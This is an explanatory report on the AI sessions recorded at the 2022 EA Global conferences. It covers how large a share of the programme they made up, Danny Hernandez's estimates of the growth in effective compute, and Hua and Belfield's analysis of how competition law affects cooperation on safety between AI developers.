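# AI talks at the EA Global conferences of 2022 in London, San Francisco and Washington DC

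## What was EA Global in 2022, and how much of it was about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. People in the movement work on broad problems they call cause areas, such as global health, farmed animals, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI risk. EA Global is the movement's main conference series. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded, runs the series and admits people by application. In 2022 EA Global met in London (15–17 April), San Francisco (29–31 July) and Washington DC (23–25 September). Local groups also organise separate, smaller conferences, called EAGx, with CEA's support.

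All three conferences took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The recordings therefore show some of what people in EA presented about AI before most of the public had used a chatbot. They also provide a limited test of the claim that EA's conferences had already turned toward AI by then.

### How the conferences worked

EA Global advertised the London meeting as a Friday reception followed by two full days of talks, workshops and meetups, plus a careers fair, at a default ticket price of £400. It offered much the same programme in San Francisco for £200. Both conferences offered discounts and help with travel costs, and the organisers urged people to apply even if they were unsure about it.

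The San Francisco conference is the best documented of the three. EA Global (2022) told attendees to expect around 1,500 people at the Palace of Fine Arts, which made it one of the largest events the series had run. The layout suggests that the organisers saw the weekend largely as a chance for people to meet. A large networking space filled the centre of the venue, with session rooms attached and a big theatre next door, and the organisers put up tents in the car park partly for one-to-one meetings.

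The organisers gave these one-to-one meetings priority over the talks. They asked attendees to book them through a networking app before the conference began, and compiled a spreadsheet with information on every attendee to help people decide whom to approach. They warned that first-time visitors often wished afterwards that they had arranged more meetings in advance. The talks were great, they wrote, but most people would often get more out of a one-to-one, so nobody should feel pressed to attend lots of sessions.

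CEA recorded the sessions in San Francisco's two theatres by default and uploaded them to YouTube unless a speaker asked it not to. *2022 EA conference talks are now live* (Nathan and Darnell, 2023) announced recordings from all three EA Global conferences and several EAGx events on 18 January 2023. It was aimed at people who could not attend and at attendees who had spent the time in meetings.

A count of the recordings therefore covers only the main-stage talks that speakers agreed to publish, and leaves out whatever 1,500 people discussed in pairs. Speakers with sensitive things to say about AI may also have declined to appear on YouTube more often than other speakers, in which case the recordings would understate how much of the conferences was about AI.

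### The recorded talks on AI

In 2022, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent text, answer questions and produce short programs, but they made frequent factual errors and could not carry out long tasks unaided. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion could make a picture from a written description. FWD50's *Governing the Artificial Intelligence lifecycle, From Data to Deployment* (2022), a programme note for a conference on digital government, described such models as capable of many tasks but notoriously hard to understand and manage.

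Work on the risks of such systems had two main branches. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA projects, divided its AI grants the same way, according to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay by the person who led its governance grantmaking. The essay defined alignment more strictly, as making systems that reliably do what their designers want even once the systems are much more capable than the designers across a broad range of tasks.

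Much of the interest in both branches came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For a longtermist, an AI system that killed or permanently disempowered humanity would harm the people then alive and also deprive every later generation of the chance to exist or flourish.

The podcast EA Talks, which republishes conference sessions, carried five San Francisco sessions specifically about AI. A sixth session, by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, was about longtermist careers in general. One title uses the abbreviation AGI, which stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

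| Conference | Speaker | Title | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Danny Hernandez | Betting on AI is like betting on semiconductors in the 70's | 58:26 | Trends behind AI progress |
| San Francisco | Haydn Belfield | Competition law is one of the most important levers for AI governance | 56:50 | AI governance |
| San Francisco | Neel Nanda | Forming your own views on AI safety (without stress!) | 46:21 | Workshop on thinking through AI risk for oneself |
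| San Francisco | Jade Leung | Priorities in AGI governance research | 28:38 | What governance researchers should produce |
| San Francisco | Ruby Bloom | Rationality & Alignment | 24:43 | Workshop on planning alignment work |
| San Francisco | Holden Karnofsky | Big needs in longtermism and how to help with them | 1:15:39 | Longtermist careers generally |

In the feed, Belfield's talk has the summary of a different session, on developing a COVID-19 vaccine, so a search by description will miss it. Leung's talk is missing from a later listing of EA Talks, although the sessions the podcast published just before and after it are still there, so a count from that listing gives 15 San Francisco sessions, four of them on AI.

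None of the known recordings from London or Washington is of an AI talk. The six from London are the opening talk and sessions on judging new projects, presenting data to the public, weapons of mass destruction, farmed fish and shrimps, and safe water. For Washington, EA Talks has five: a conversation with the economist Chris Blattman about why wars happen, workshops on giving feedback and on executive function, an orientation for newcomers, and the closing session. EA Global's *Nuclear risk* is a sixth, and Nathan and Darnell highlighted two more, on biosecurity and on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. The full YouTube playlists may be longer than these lists, and Washington's list is certainly incomplete, so an AI talk from either city could be missing.

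### AI's share of the 2022 programme

The five AI sessions make up 29% of the 17 San Francisco recordings in the feed. They account for almost the same share of the running time, about 3 hours 35 minutes out of 12 hours 48 minutes. Without the opening session and an orientation for first-time attendees, they make up a third of the recordings.

AI was also the largest cause area in the San Francisco set. Global health, poverty and wellbeing had three sessions: one on scaling up anti-poverty programmes, one on how to measure wellbeing, and a talk by the charity evaluator GiveWell in the closing session. One session covered farmed animals, another covered the COVID-19 vaccine project, and a panel brought together founders of new charities in several fields. Most of the others were about careers, decisions or how to use the conference, and would have been useful to people in any cause area.

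Across all three conferences the share is much lower, at 5 of 31 known recordings, or 16%. All five were in San Francisco, which is unlikely to be pure luck. If the five AI sessions were spread at random over the 31 recordings, that would happen about one time in 27. This calculation should not carry much weight, because neither the conference organisers nor the podcast's editors choose sessions at random. A plain explanation is that the San Francisco Bay Area is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and several groups that work on alignment. Washington's programme similarly leaned toward the business of its own city, with sessions on nuclear policy, biosecurity and war.

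The podcast editors' choice of sessions matters more for the San Francisco figure. In a description from 2023 or later, they write that they had lately been focusing on pandemic prevention, founding charities and AI safety. If they already had those preferences in 2022, AI talks were more likely than average to enter the feed, and 29% may be somewhat high. The lack of AI talks from London would then be a little more telling, because the editors would have been looking for them and still published none.

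All five AI sessions on the San Francisco list entered the feed between 4 September and 29 October 2022, a month or more before ChatGPT came out, so hindsight did not shape that list. Nathan and Darnell made their selection seven weeks after the release, when interest in chatbots was soaring. Of the six EA Global talks they highlighted, only Hernandez's was about AI. The others covered communicating data in the pandemic, aquatic animals, scaling anti-poverty programmes, biosecurity and cash transfers. However, they chose two talks from each conference and seem to have wanted a range of topics, so the one-in-six share probably reflects that preference more than the balance of the programme.

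The feed also includes AI talks from other conferences, so a quick look at it suggests that EA Global featured more AI than it did. At a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative conference, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy spoke about AI, and at EAGxOxford, Rohin Shah of DeepMind introduced the alignment problem. These talks are good evidence that people around EA cared about AI in 2022, but the figures above exclude them because they were not part of EA Global.

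### What the opening sessions stressed

AI does not appear in the EA Talks summary of the opening session in London, an obvious place for the organisers to announce a change of direction. According to the summary, Amy Labenz of CEA spoke about putting one-to-one meetings first and about the growth of the community and its conferences, and announced grants for EAGx events in Mexico and India. MacAskill then reviewed the movement's history, explained how to get the most from the weekend, and encouraged people to be ambitious and to treat their opportunity to do good as an enormous responsibility. He also covered some risks to EA's culture and gave examples of successful projects.

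The San Francisco opening session ran for 70 minutes, most of it apparently a conversation between MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, with Simran Dhaliwal as moderator. The podcast's note on it lists no topics, and the organisers did not bill it as a discussion of AI. AI may well have come up, though, because both men were prominent longtermists and MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, was due out that summer.

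The San Francisco and Washington conferences also closed with sessions on subjects other than AI. In San Francisco, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, and Olivia Larsen spoke about GiveWell's growth from a group of friends into an organisation that directed more than $500 million to global health and development in 2021. Washington closed with a conversation between two journalists, Matthew Yglesias and Kelsey Piper. These choices fit a movement with several priorities. AI had a large place at one conference but did not set the theme for the whole weekend.

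### Earlier and later conferences

EA Global had covered AI since at least 2015, when the programme included a panel on AI risk. Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later became a director at Google DeepMind, spoke at two of the conferences in 2017. His *Select Recorded Talks* lists a 30-minute talk in London, "AI Governance", and a slightly more introductory 35-minute talk in Boston, "The AI Revolution and International Politics". AI governance had therefore been a subject at EA Global for at least five years when Belfield and Leung spoke about it in San Francisco in 2022.

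London's earlier recordings complicate the idea of a turn toward AI, because they don't show a steady rise in talks on the subject. London had a talk on AI governance in 2017, but EA Talks has no AI session among its ten recordings from London 2021 or its six from 2022. Many of the 2021 recordings are about careers and community-building, and others cover nuclear weapons and founding charities. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spoke that year about how the movement divided its efforts among causes, and MacAskill took questions for an hour. AI may have come up in either session, but neither was about it.

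Two sets of recordings from 2023 allow a comparison with the months after ChatGPT's release. Aaron Bergman's separate podcast feed, *EAG Talks*, includes two AI sessions from the Bay Area conference early that year. In one, Ethan Perez of Anthropic described using AI systems to uncover risks in other AI systems. In the other, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, discussed how one might try to align AGI without further fundamental progress in the field. EA Talks has a third, Katja Grace's "Will AI end everything? A guide to guessing". Five other known sessions from that conference covered other subjects, including comparing welfare across species, state bioweapons programmes, and Russia, Ukraine and NATO.

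Bergman has four sessions from London 2023. David Krueger's "Mistakes were made? A critical look at how EA approached AI safety" is the only one about AI.

| Conference | Known recordings | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| London 2021 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| London 2022 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| San Francisco 2022 | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Washington DC 2022 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Bay Area 2023 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| London 2023 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

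The percentages are rough because the numbers are small and come from different selections. The Bay Area figure for 2023 is based on eight recordings, so a single session moves it by more than twelve points. That is more than the gap between 2022 and 2023, so the table is not good evidence that ChatGPT caused a jump in AI sessions in California. London's change from none to one is even weaker evidence. In 2022, the two places differed from each other by more than either changed between years, so a description of EA Global based on San Francisco alone would be misleading.

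The content of the talks did change between 2022 and 2023. In July 2022, Hernandez used the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a unit for thinking about future progress. The note for Perez's 2023 session mentioned ChatGPT as a name readers would already know. Krueger's title suggests that by mid-2023 EA had worked on AI safety long enough for people to criticise its record.

People in EA kept arguing about how far the movement should shift toward AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a later essay, says that some people see EA as a legacy movement that the AI safety movement has overtaken, while others want it to refocus on causes such as global health and animal welfare. The essay argues that EA should take on the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, while continuing to work on the older causes.

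## What did speakers say about AI progress and alignment research?

Danny Hernandez gave the main recorded talk on AI progress, "Betting on AI is like betting on semiconductors in the 70's", in San Francisco. Hernandez was an early researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and was known for measuring how fast the inputs to AI were growing. According to the abstract that EA Talks published, he discussed three exponential trends behind AI progress (better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending) and considered what AI systems might be able to do if those trends continued for another 10–20 years.

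The talk has no known transcript, and its abstract contains no growth rates. Hernandez gave rates in two long podcast interviews, where he made much the same argument. The first is Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the second is Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023). Any reconstruction of his calculation has to rely on these interviews, and he may have used somewhat different figures in the talk.

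### Three trends that multiply

An AI model learns through an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and the total is called its training compute. Developers can increase this total by spending more money or by buying hardware that performs more operations per dollar. Better algorithms let a model reach the same level of ability with fewer operations.

For hardware, Hernandez relied on Moore's law, which he described as a doubling of efficiency every two years since the 1960s. Until about 2012, this was the main reason AI experiments grew. Then a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs much more accurately than earlier systems, which experts had assembled by hand, and developers began to invest heavily in larger models. In *AI and Compute*, Hernandez, Dario Amodei and colleagues counted the operations used to train the largest neural networks. Hernandez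 told Koehler and colleagues that the count rose tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, or about 300,000-fold in total.

Hernandez measured how much algorithms had improved in *AI and Efficiency*, a paper with Tom Brown. He trained well-known image models on the same set of photographs and counted how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2018 the best methods needed 25 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Because the data and the target accuracy stayed the same, the saving came from the algorithms.

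Hernandez regarded 25-fold as a minimum, partly because the measurement doesn't count the benefit of a method that makes something possible for the first time. Progress in machine translation had been faster, and in 2020 he put it at 60-fold over two to three years, thanks to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2023 he put the Transformer's gain at something like 50-fold in a single year, so his figures for breakthroughs are much rougher than the one for AlexNet.

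The trends multiply. A developer who runs ten times as many operations, each of which achieves twice as much, is in the same position as one who runs twenty times as many with the old algorithms. Hernandez called the combined quantity effective compute. He defined it as the compute it would have taken to bring the models of 2012 up to the abilities of 2018 by scaling alone. His measurements give an increase of 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million times. He acknowledged that this definition has a problem, because some old designs stop improving at a certain point however much compute they get. The total is therefore better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

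In the Clearer Thinking interview he broke down the growth between 2012 and 2018 further, into about 40,000-fold from spending, 8-fold from hardware and 44-fold from algorithms, which multiply to about 14 million-fold. The figure for algorithms looks high for six years, since his own estimate of a doubling every 16 months gives only about 23-fold. Even with the higher figure, spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale for factors that multiply.

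### Counting in jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Few people have any intuition for what 14 million times more effective compute would do, so Hernandez converted the growth into jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020). He estimated that this jump took 300 to 600 times more effective compute. People who knew both models could then consider how often such jumps happen and what another would do to a system that people already found useful.

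The arithmetic is short. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, it grows by a factor of G^T over T years. If one jump needs a J-fold increase, the number of jumps in T years is:

T × log G / log J

Suppose, for example, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and each jump needs a hundredfold increase. Each jump would then take two years, so there would be five in ten years.

By Hernandez's rates from 2023, spending on the largest models grows two- to fourfold a year and hardware doubles every two years, which is 1.4-fold a year. He gave a doubling time of 16 months for algorithms but mentioned later work that pointed to 12 or 9, so the annual gain is 1.7- to 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 4.8- to 14-fold a year. A jump then takes 2.1 to 4.1 years, and a decade brings 2.4 to 4.7 jumps.

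His rule of thumb was one jump every two years, about the time he saw between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That matches the boom of 2012–2018, when compute grew tenfold a year. The rule assumed constant growth rates, but in the same interview he estimated that growth in spending had already slowed from about eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold.

The reference to semiconductors in the talk's title comes from the same way of thinking. In 2020 Hernandez argued that anyone in the 1960s who knew Moore's law would last could have predicted the internet and smartphones and planned investments in basic science 30 or 40 years ahead. His interviewer, Koehler, couldn't quite see how cheaper computation led to those particular inventions. Hernandez replied that people could draw a curve showing when a warehouse-sized computer would fit on a desk and then in a pocket, and when most people would be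 able to afford one. Depending on the growth rate, the pocket computer might have been 20 years away or a thousand.

This is a good argument for caring about growth rates, but it starts from a trend that we now know lasted. Hernandez thought it a safe bet that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates for perhaps 10 or 20 years, because they had done so for a long time. That reasoning is stronger for hardware, which had a record of about 60 years, than for algorithms, which he had measured only from 2012.

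### Where the extrapolation could fail

Hernandez expected spending to be the first trend to level off. In 2023 he estimated that the most expensive models cost between $20 million and $100 million to train. His example of a really large investment was a new chip factory, which costs roughly $30 billion. Starting from $100 million, spending would reach that amount in about four years if it quadrupled each year, or about eight if it doubled. He thought commercial excitement would keep spending growing for at least a few years. If it then stopped growing, progress at his other two rates would still produce a jump, but only every 4.5 to 7.4 years.

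In 2020 Hernandez said that conventional processors had stopped improving at their old rate some time after 2000, and that he did not know whether that rate would return. He also saw some chance that specialised AI chips would greatly improve efficiency. Such chips had historically been poor investments because general-purpose processors overtook them within two to four years.

Both points have since become clearer. In his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy reported that the time between chip generations was increasing. The industry had given up its shared roadmap about ten years earlier because the targets had become too hard. Hennessy also treated the success of specialised chips as settled, and attributed it to their more efficient parallel computation and lower overheads. Better design has therefore made up for at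 least some of the slowdown in Moore's law.

Another worry is that developers will run out of data. Hernandez thought they were already using nearly all of the useful internet by 2023. He considered a data shortage plausible, but less likely to stall progress than a slowdown in Moore's law, a limit on investment or a shortage of exceptionally talented researchers. He suggested that the supply of environments in which models could keep learning might matter more than the supply of text. He didn't elaborate, saying it was hard to speculate about because a solution would be worth so much. Models that learn from fewer examples would also help. In 2020 he had named this ability as one to watch, since game-playing systems often needed something like 10,000 human lifetimes of practice.

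The hardest step is predicting abilities from effective compute. Spencer Greenberg, the host of *Clearer Thinking*, suggested to Hernandez that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might feel much smaller than earlier ones even if compute kept growing. Hernandez saw no real evidence of diminishing returns. He said that average scores across many benchmarks improved smoothly with scale and that larger models needed fewer examples to learn a new task. But he accepted that progress on any single ability was noisy and hard to predict. For example, on a test of which object an ambiguous sentence refers to, systems scored 70–80% in 2016 or 2017, and GPT-2 or GPT-3 effectively solved it soon afterwards.

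He also expected thresholds like the one in speech recognition, which had improved steadily for years but frustrated people until it reached about 95% accuracy and became broadly useful. More speculatively, he suggested that if a human brain is mostly a chimpanzee brain scaled up about fourfold, a modest increase in compute can sometimes make an enormous difference. These examples are reasons to expect surprises, but they don't indicate when the next one will come.

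Hernandez gave the opposing case himself in 2020. He said researchers might be measuring progress on the wrong problems, and breakthroughs on the problems that matter might come only every several years. He advised people to give some weight to both views. By 2023 he was arguing for at least a 10% chance that, within about ten years, general AI systems would do his job and all his colleagues' jobs as well as he and his colleagues could.

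### How the forecast has held up

The talk looked ahead to between 2032 and 2042, so the data available by the end of 2026 can test only the early part of the forecast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Multiplying Hernandez's 2023 rates for hardware and spending gives growth of between 2.8-fold and 5.7-fold. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI counted all AI chips sold while Hernandez was concerned with the largest training runs.

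Hernandez said that his measurement of algorithmic progress was probably an underestimate, and a later estimate supports him. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, well above the 2.5-fold at the top of his range.

The table applies the formula to each set of rates, with a jump again taken as a 300- to 600-fold increase.

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years per jump | Jumps in ten years |
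|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez's measurements, 2012–2018 | 17-fold | 2.0–2.3 | 4.4–4.9 |
| Hernandez in 2023, lowest rates | 4.8-fold | 3.7–4.1 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Hernandez in 2023, highest rates | 14-fold | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–4.7 |
| Epoch AI for chips, Ho and colleagues for algorithms | 15-fold | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–4.7 |

The later estimates imply about two jumps since July 2022, close to Hernandez's rule of thumb. The last row is the least certain because it uses chip sales as a stand-in for the compute in the largest training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that stand-in. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had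 typically been too high.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Spending contributed most of the growth in Hernandez's figures for 2012–2018, whereas algorithms contribute about two-thirds of the growth in the later estimates, on the same logarithmic scale. A forecast made in 2022 using Hernandez's overall pace would have been roughly right, but one based only on the growth in computing power would have predicted much less progress. In 2020, Hernandez had called any model of AI progress based on compute alone or algorithms alone "kind of doomed".

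### Planning alignment research

There is much less material from the conferences on alignment research. Ruby Bloom, a team lead at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, ran the San Francisco workshop "Rationality & Alignment", for which only an abstract is available in writing. Bloom led participants through structured planning steps, asking them to think about their own plans for working on alignment and what it would take to solve the problem. The workshop was based on the idea that people in EA would work on alignment more efficiently if they were more rational and reflected more on their own thinking. That is plausible, but the abstract contains no evidence for it and doesn't include the plans participants made.

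No known recording from the three conferences presents a technical result in alignment. The recordings on EA Talks that came closer to the research were from that year's Stanford Existential Risks Initiative conference, where Buck Shlegeris spoke about alignment and the work of Redwood Research.

Hernandez's interviews give a better idea of the steps such a plan might include. In 2023 he distinguished giving models good values from measuring how far anyone had succeeded. He treated mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, as another line of research. An early example was Microscope, a collection of images that OpenAI researchers released so that others could look up what individual neurons in several well-known models were doing.

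He also recommended writing down in advance what fast and slow progress would each look like in five years, a habit that would suit a workshop like Bloom's. At his 2023 rates, five years would bring between one and two jumps in effective compute. An alignment plan drawn up in San Francisco would therefore have had to work on systems at least as different from those of 2022 as GPT-3 was from GPT-2.

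## What did speakers propose for governing AI?

Two of the recorded San Francisco talks were about AI governance, and none are known from London or Washington. Jade Leung spoke about what researchers in the field should produce. Haydn Belfield, whose talk has a much fuller written record, argued for using competition law in "Competition law is one of the most important levers for AI governance".

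Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge. He presented joint work with Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer affiliated with the group. According to CSER, he introduced competition law to newcomers, then showed how 14 proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies could break it and how to reduce that risk. He ended by arguing that competition law would matter across a range of possible futures for AI. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) had already set out the legal analysis behind the talk.

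### Why competition law both helps and hinders

Competition law protects rivalry between companies because rivalry tends to bring lower prices, better products and more innovation. It bans agreements that restrict competition, forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and lets regulators block harmful mergers. The rules on dominance and mergers can help AI governance by keeping a few developers from gathering too much power, but the ban on agreements can make it harder for developers to cooperate on safety. A developer that delays a product for more safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so cautious developers may want their rivals to promise to delay too, but a competition regulator could see that promise as a cartel.

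Hua and Belfield concentrated on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans anticompetitive agreements between companies. It applies to American companies if their conduct affects trade in the EU. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and companies can break the law by making an agreement they never carry out. If the agreement fixes prices or limits output, regulators don't have to prove that it did harm.

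Companies can still defend an agreement that restricts competition, but they must prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that every restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. American courts weigh benefits against harms in a similar way for most agreements, but usually condemn price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output without this weighing.

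The European Commission, which enforces the EU rules, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order the company to end the agreement, and anyone the agreement harmed can sue for damages.

### Fourteen ways for rivals to cooperate

Hua and Belfield divided the 14 forms of cooperation into those to use now and those to use when AI is much more advanced. The table regroups them by legal risk, based on the paper's assessment of each.

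| Legal risk | Form of cooperation | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Assist Clause | Stop competing with a developer that is close to AGI, and help it |
| High | Heads-up before release | Show rivals unpublished research or products so that they can raise concerns |
| High | Publication norms | Agree how to publish dangerous research, or whether to withhold it |
| Medium | Mutual monitoring | Inspect each other's development work |
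| Medium | Shared red-teaming | Attack each other's systems to find weaknesses |
| Medium | Incident sharing | Tell each other what went wrong in safety tests |
| Medium | Compute accounting | Report how much computing power major projects used |
| Medium | Seconding staff | Lend researchers or engineers to a rival |
| Low | Third-party auditing | Let an independent body check their systems |
| Low | Bias and safety bounties | Reward people who report problems |
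| Low | Windfall Clause | Promise to give away part of any enormous profits |
| Low | Secure enclaves | Develop protected environments for running AI software |
| Low | Standard benchmarks | Use common tests of qualities such as fairness and safety |
| Low | Standard audit trails | Keep comparable logs of how systems operate |

The high-risk forms could all lead rivals to limit or delay releases. Advance notice is legally safer if the recipients cannot delay the release, and safer still if the developer sends its work to an independent body that applies published criteria. Publication norms are usually lawful when they only offer guidance or expert advice. If some research is too dangerous to publish openly, companies could more easily defend releasing a redacted version, or sharing it with a trusted circle, than agreeing to withhold it altogether.

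The risk in the medium-risk forms comes from the information companies exchange. A company that knows a rival's costs and research plans can predict what the rival will do and compete less hard. The risk is greatest when the information is private, recent and specific to one company, which is also when it is most useful for safety. Hua and Belfield mainly proposed that an independent third party collect the information and share it only in aggregated or anonymous form. This is especially important for compute accounting, because computing power is a large part of a developer's costs. Seconded staff would need strict contracts, legal training and desks far from the sales team, though Hua and Belfield doubted that companies could prevent every leak even then.

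The low-risk forms also come with conditions. Auditors must be independent and should be open to all developers on fair terms, since a company that can't get certified might struggle to do business. Standards should be voluntary, and rivals should be able to help set them. Secure enclaves raise few problems when an AI company develops them with a chip maker, because the two sell complementary products, but an agreement between AI developers has to follow the rules for standards. The Windfall Clause becomes risky only if rivals promise one another to sign it and then hold back sales to avoid triggering it. They would have less incentive to hold back if the levy applied only to profits above a threshold such as $1 trillion and rose in steps.

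Much of this advice depends on finding an outside body with enough expertise to do the work. Hua and Belfield often suggested the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the largest Western technology companies, but accepted that sometimes only a competitor might have the skills.

### How the Assist Clause would fare

In the Assist Clause of its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years. OpenAI wanted to prevent a last-minute race in which developers neglect safety.

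OpenAI made this promise publicly and on its own, and Article 101 does not cover decisions that a company truly makes alone. That could change if other developers responded with matching promises, because regulators can treat a series of public announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. In a 2016 case, the Commission took the preliminary view that shipping lines had broken the law by announcing future price rises, even without a direct agreement. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to persuade its rivals to adopt the clause.

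If a rival comes close to AGI and OpenAI wants to keep its promise, OpenAI could slow its own work or move its researchers to safety work. This is lawful as long as OpenAI doesn't discuss the timing or method with the rival, but it fulfills only the promise to stop competing, not the promise to help. Felstead (2025) pointed out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an analysis of American law, that the rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and that this consent could turn the arrangement into an agreement.

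That help might take the form of joint research. The EU automatically exempts some joint research, but under the rules Hua and Belfield analysed, companies that already compete lose the exemption if their combined market share exceeds 25%. If the leader had 30% of the existing market and OpenAI had 15%, their combined 45% would exceed that limit and fall in the range, roughly 40–50%, where Hua and Belfield thought competition concerns might start. If AGI created an entirely new market, regulators would instead consider whether each company could have built AGI alone, how close they were to launching it, and whether any serious competitors remained.

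Without the automatic exemption, the companies would have to meet all four conditions:

- **Benefits:** They could point to a safer, better-tested system, but would need evidence that working together had made it safer. This is difficult because competition law generally assumes that racing gives consumers better products. Savings from combining complementary skills would be easier to prove.
- **Consumers' share:** Users would have to gain more from the extra safety than they lost through higher prices or less choice.
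- **Indispensability:** The defence would fail if something less drastic, such as outside audits, could achieve the same safety.
- **Remaining competition:** Other companies would still have to be competing seriously to build AGI.

Hua and Belfield saw a catch-22 in the last condition. An agreement is more likely to be lawful when more competitors remain, but it then does less to reduce racing. They recommended cooperating early, leaving some viable competitors outside the agreement, and moving the assisting company's staff to safety research instead of dismissing them.

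The advice to cooperate early is hard to follow because the clause is typically triggered only about two years before AGI is expected. By then the leader is close to success and OpenAI might be too, which is when the legal risk is greatest. Cooperation is more likely to be lawful earlier, when there is less need for the clause.

### Would competition law matter in different AI futures?

Hua and Belfield published the fullest written version of this part of the talk on Verfassungsblog less than three weeks after the conference. Their essay, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), examines how six features of AI development would affect regulators' ability to detect and remedy breaches.

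They expected the law to work better against private companies than against states or state-linked companies, which might claim immunity. Market power should also be easier to prove if one company dominates than if dozens compete. A system made up of many separate services would be easier to monitor and break up than a single AI agent. The law would also work better if computing power were the scarcest input, because regulators can measure it and transfer it to a competitor, whereas skilled staff may leave and privacy law protects much of the data. This advantage may become less useful as better algorithms contribute more to AI progress, a trend described in the previous section.

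The two remaining features were capability and speed. Companies with highly capable AI might use it to hide a cartel, or become so wealthy that regulators hesitated to challenge them. Fast progress would leave regulators less time to act before competitors went out of business.

Hua and Belfield concluded that enforcement would remain strong in many scenarios, but they mostly varied one feature at a time and didn't estimate how likely each scenario was. A central worry for many longtermists is highly capable AI that arrives quickly, which combines two of the conditions under which they expected enforcement to weaken. They also didn't compare competition law with other tools, such as safety regulation. Their written work gives AI governance researchers good reason to understand competition law, but it doesn't show that competition law is one of the most important tools.

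### Objections and replies

Regulators might choose to tolerate agreements that make AI safer. The European Commission set some precedent when it allowed companies to cooperate on supplying scarce essential products during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hua and Belfield thought this might lead to a more flexible approach, but they warned companies not to rely on leniency. A competitor that had fallen behind could complain, and complainants drove the Commission's cases against Google and Microsoft. In the United States, private companies and state attorneys general can sue even if federal authorities do nothing.

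A large company might also simply pay the fine. The authors replied that the Commission can order the company to end the agreement and impose daily penalties until it complies. Microsoft's penalties for defying an earlier order came to €280.5 million before a court reduced them. A company of that size could afford such a sum, so the power to end the agreement is probably the stronger deterrent.

Others worry that companies will use safety as a pretext for collusion. Hua and Belfield noted that large developers could write publication norms to hold back a smaller rival. They also cited a case in which detergent makers' cooperation on an environmental goal turned into a cartel. Their proposed safeguards were open participation, limits on any one company's influence, and always choosing the least restrictive option. American courts have also been sceptical of safety arguments for limiting competition.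 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Belfield co-wrote with Brundage, Avin, Wang and others, describes a Supreme Court case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The hardest objection to answer is that enforcement is slow. According to Hua and Belfield, the European Commission's investigation of Google Search lasted eight years. Hernandez's rule of thumb was that AI makes a jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 every two years, which would mean four such jumps in that time. Hua and Belfield replied that the Commission can order a company to stop the conduct under investigation before the case ends, as it did with the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, but they acknowledged that it rarely uses this power. In their 2022 essay, they conceded that a fine several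 years later might not restore competition.

### What has happened since

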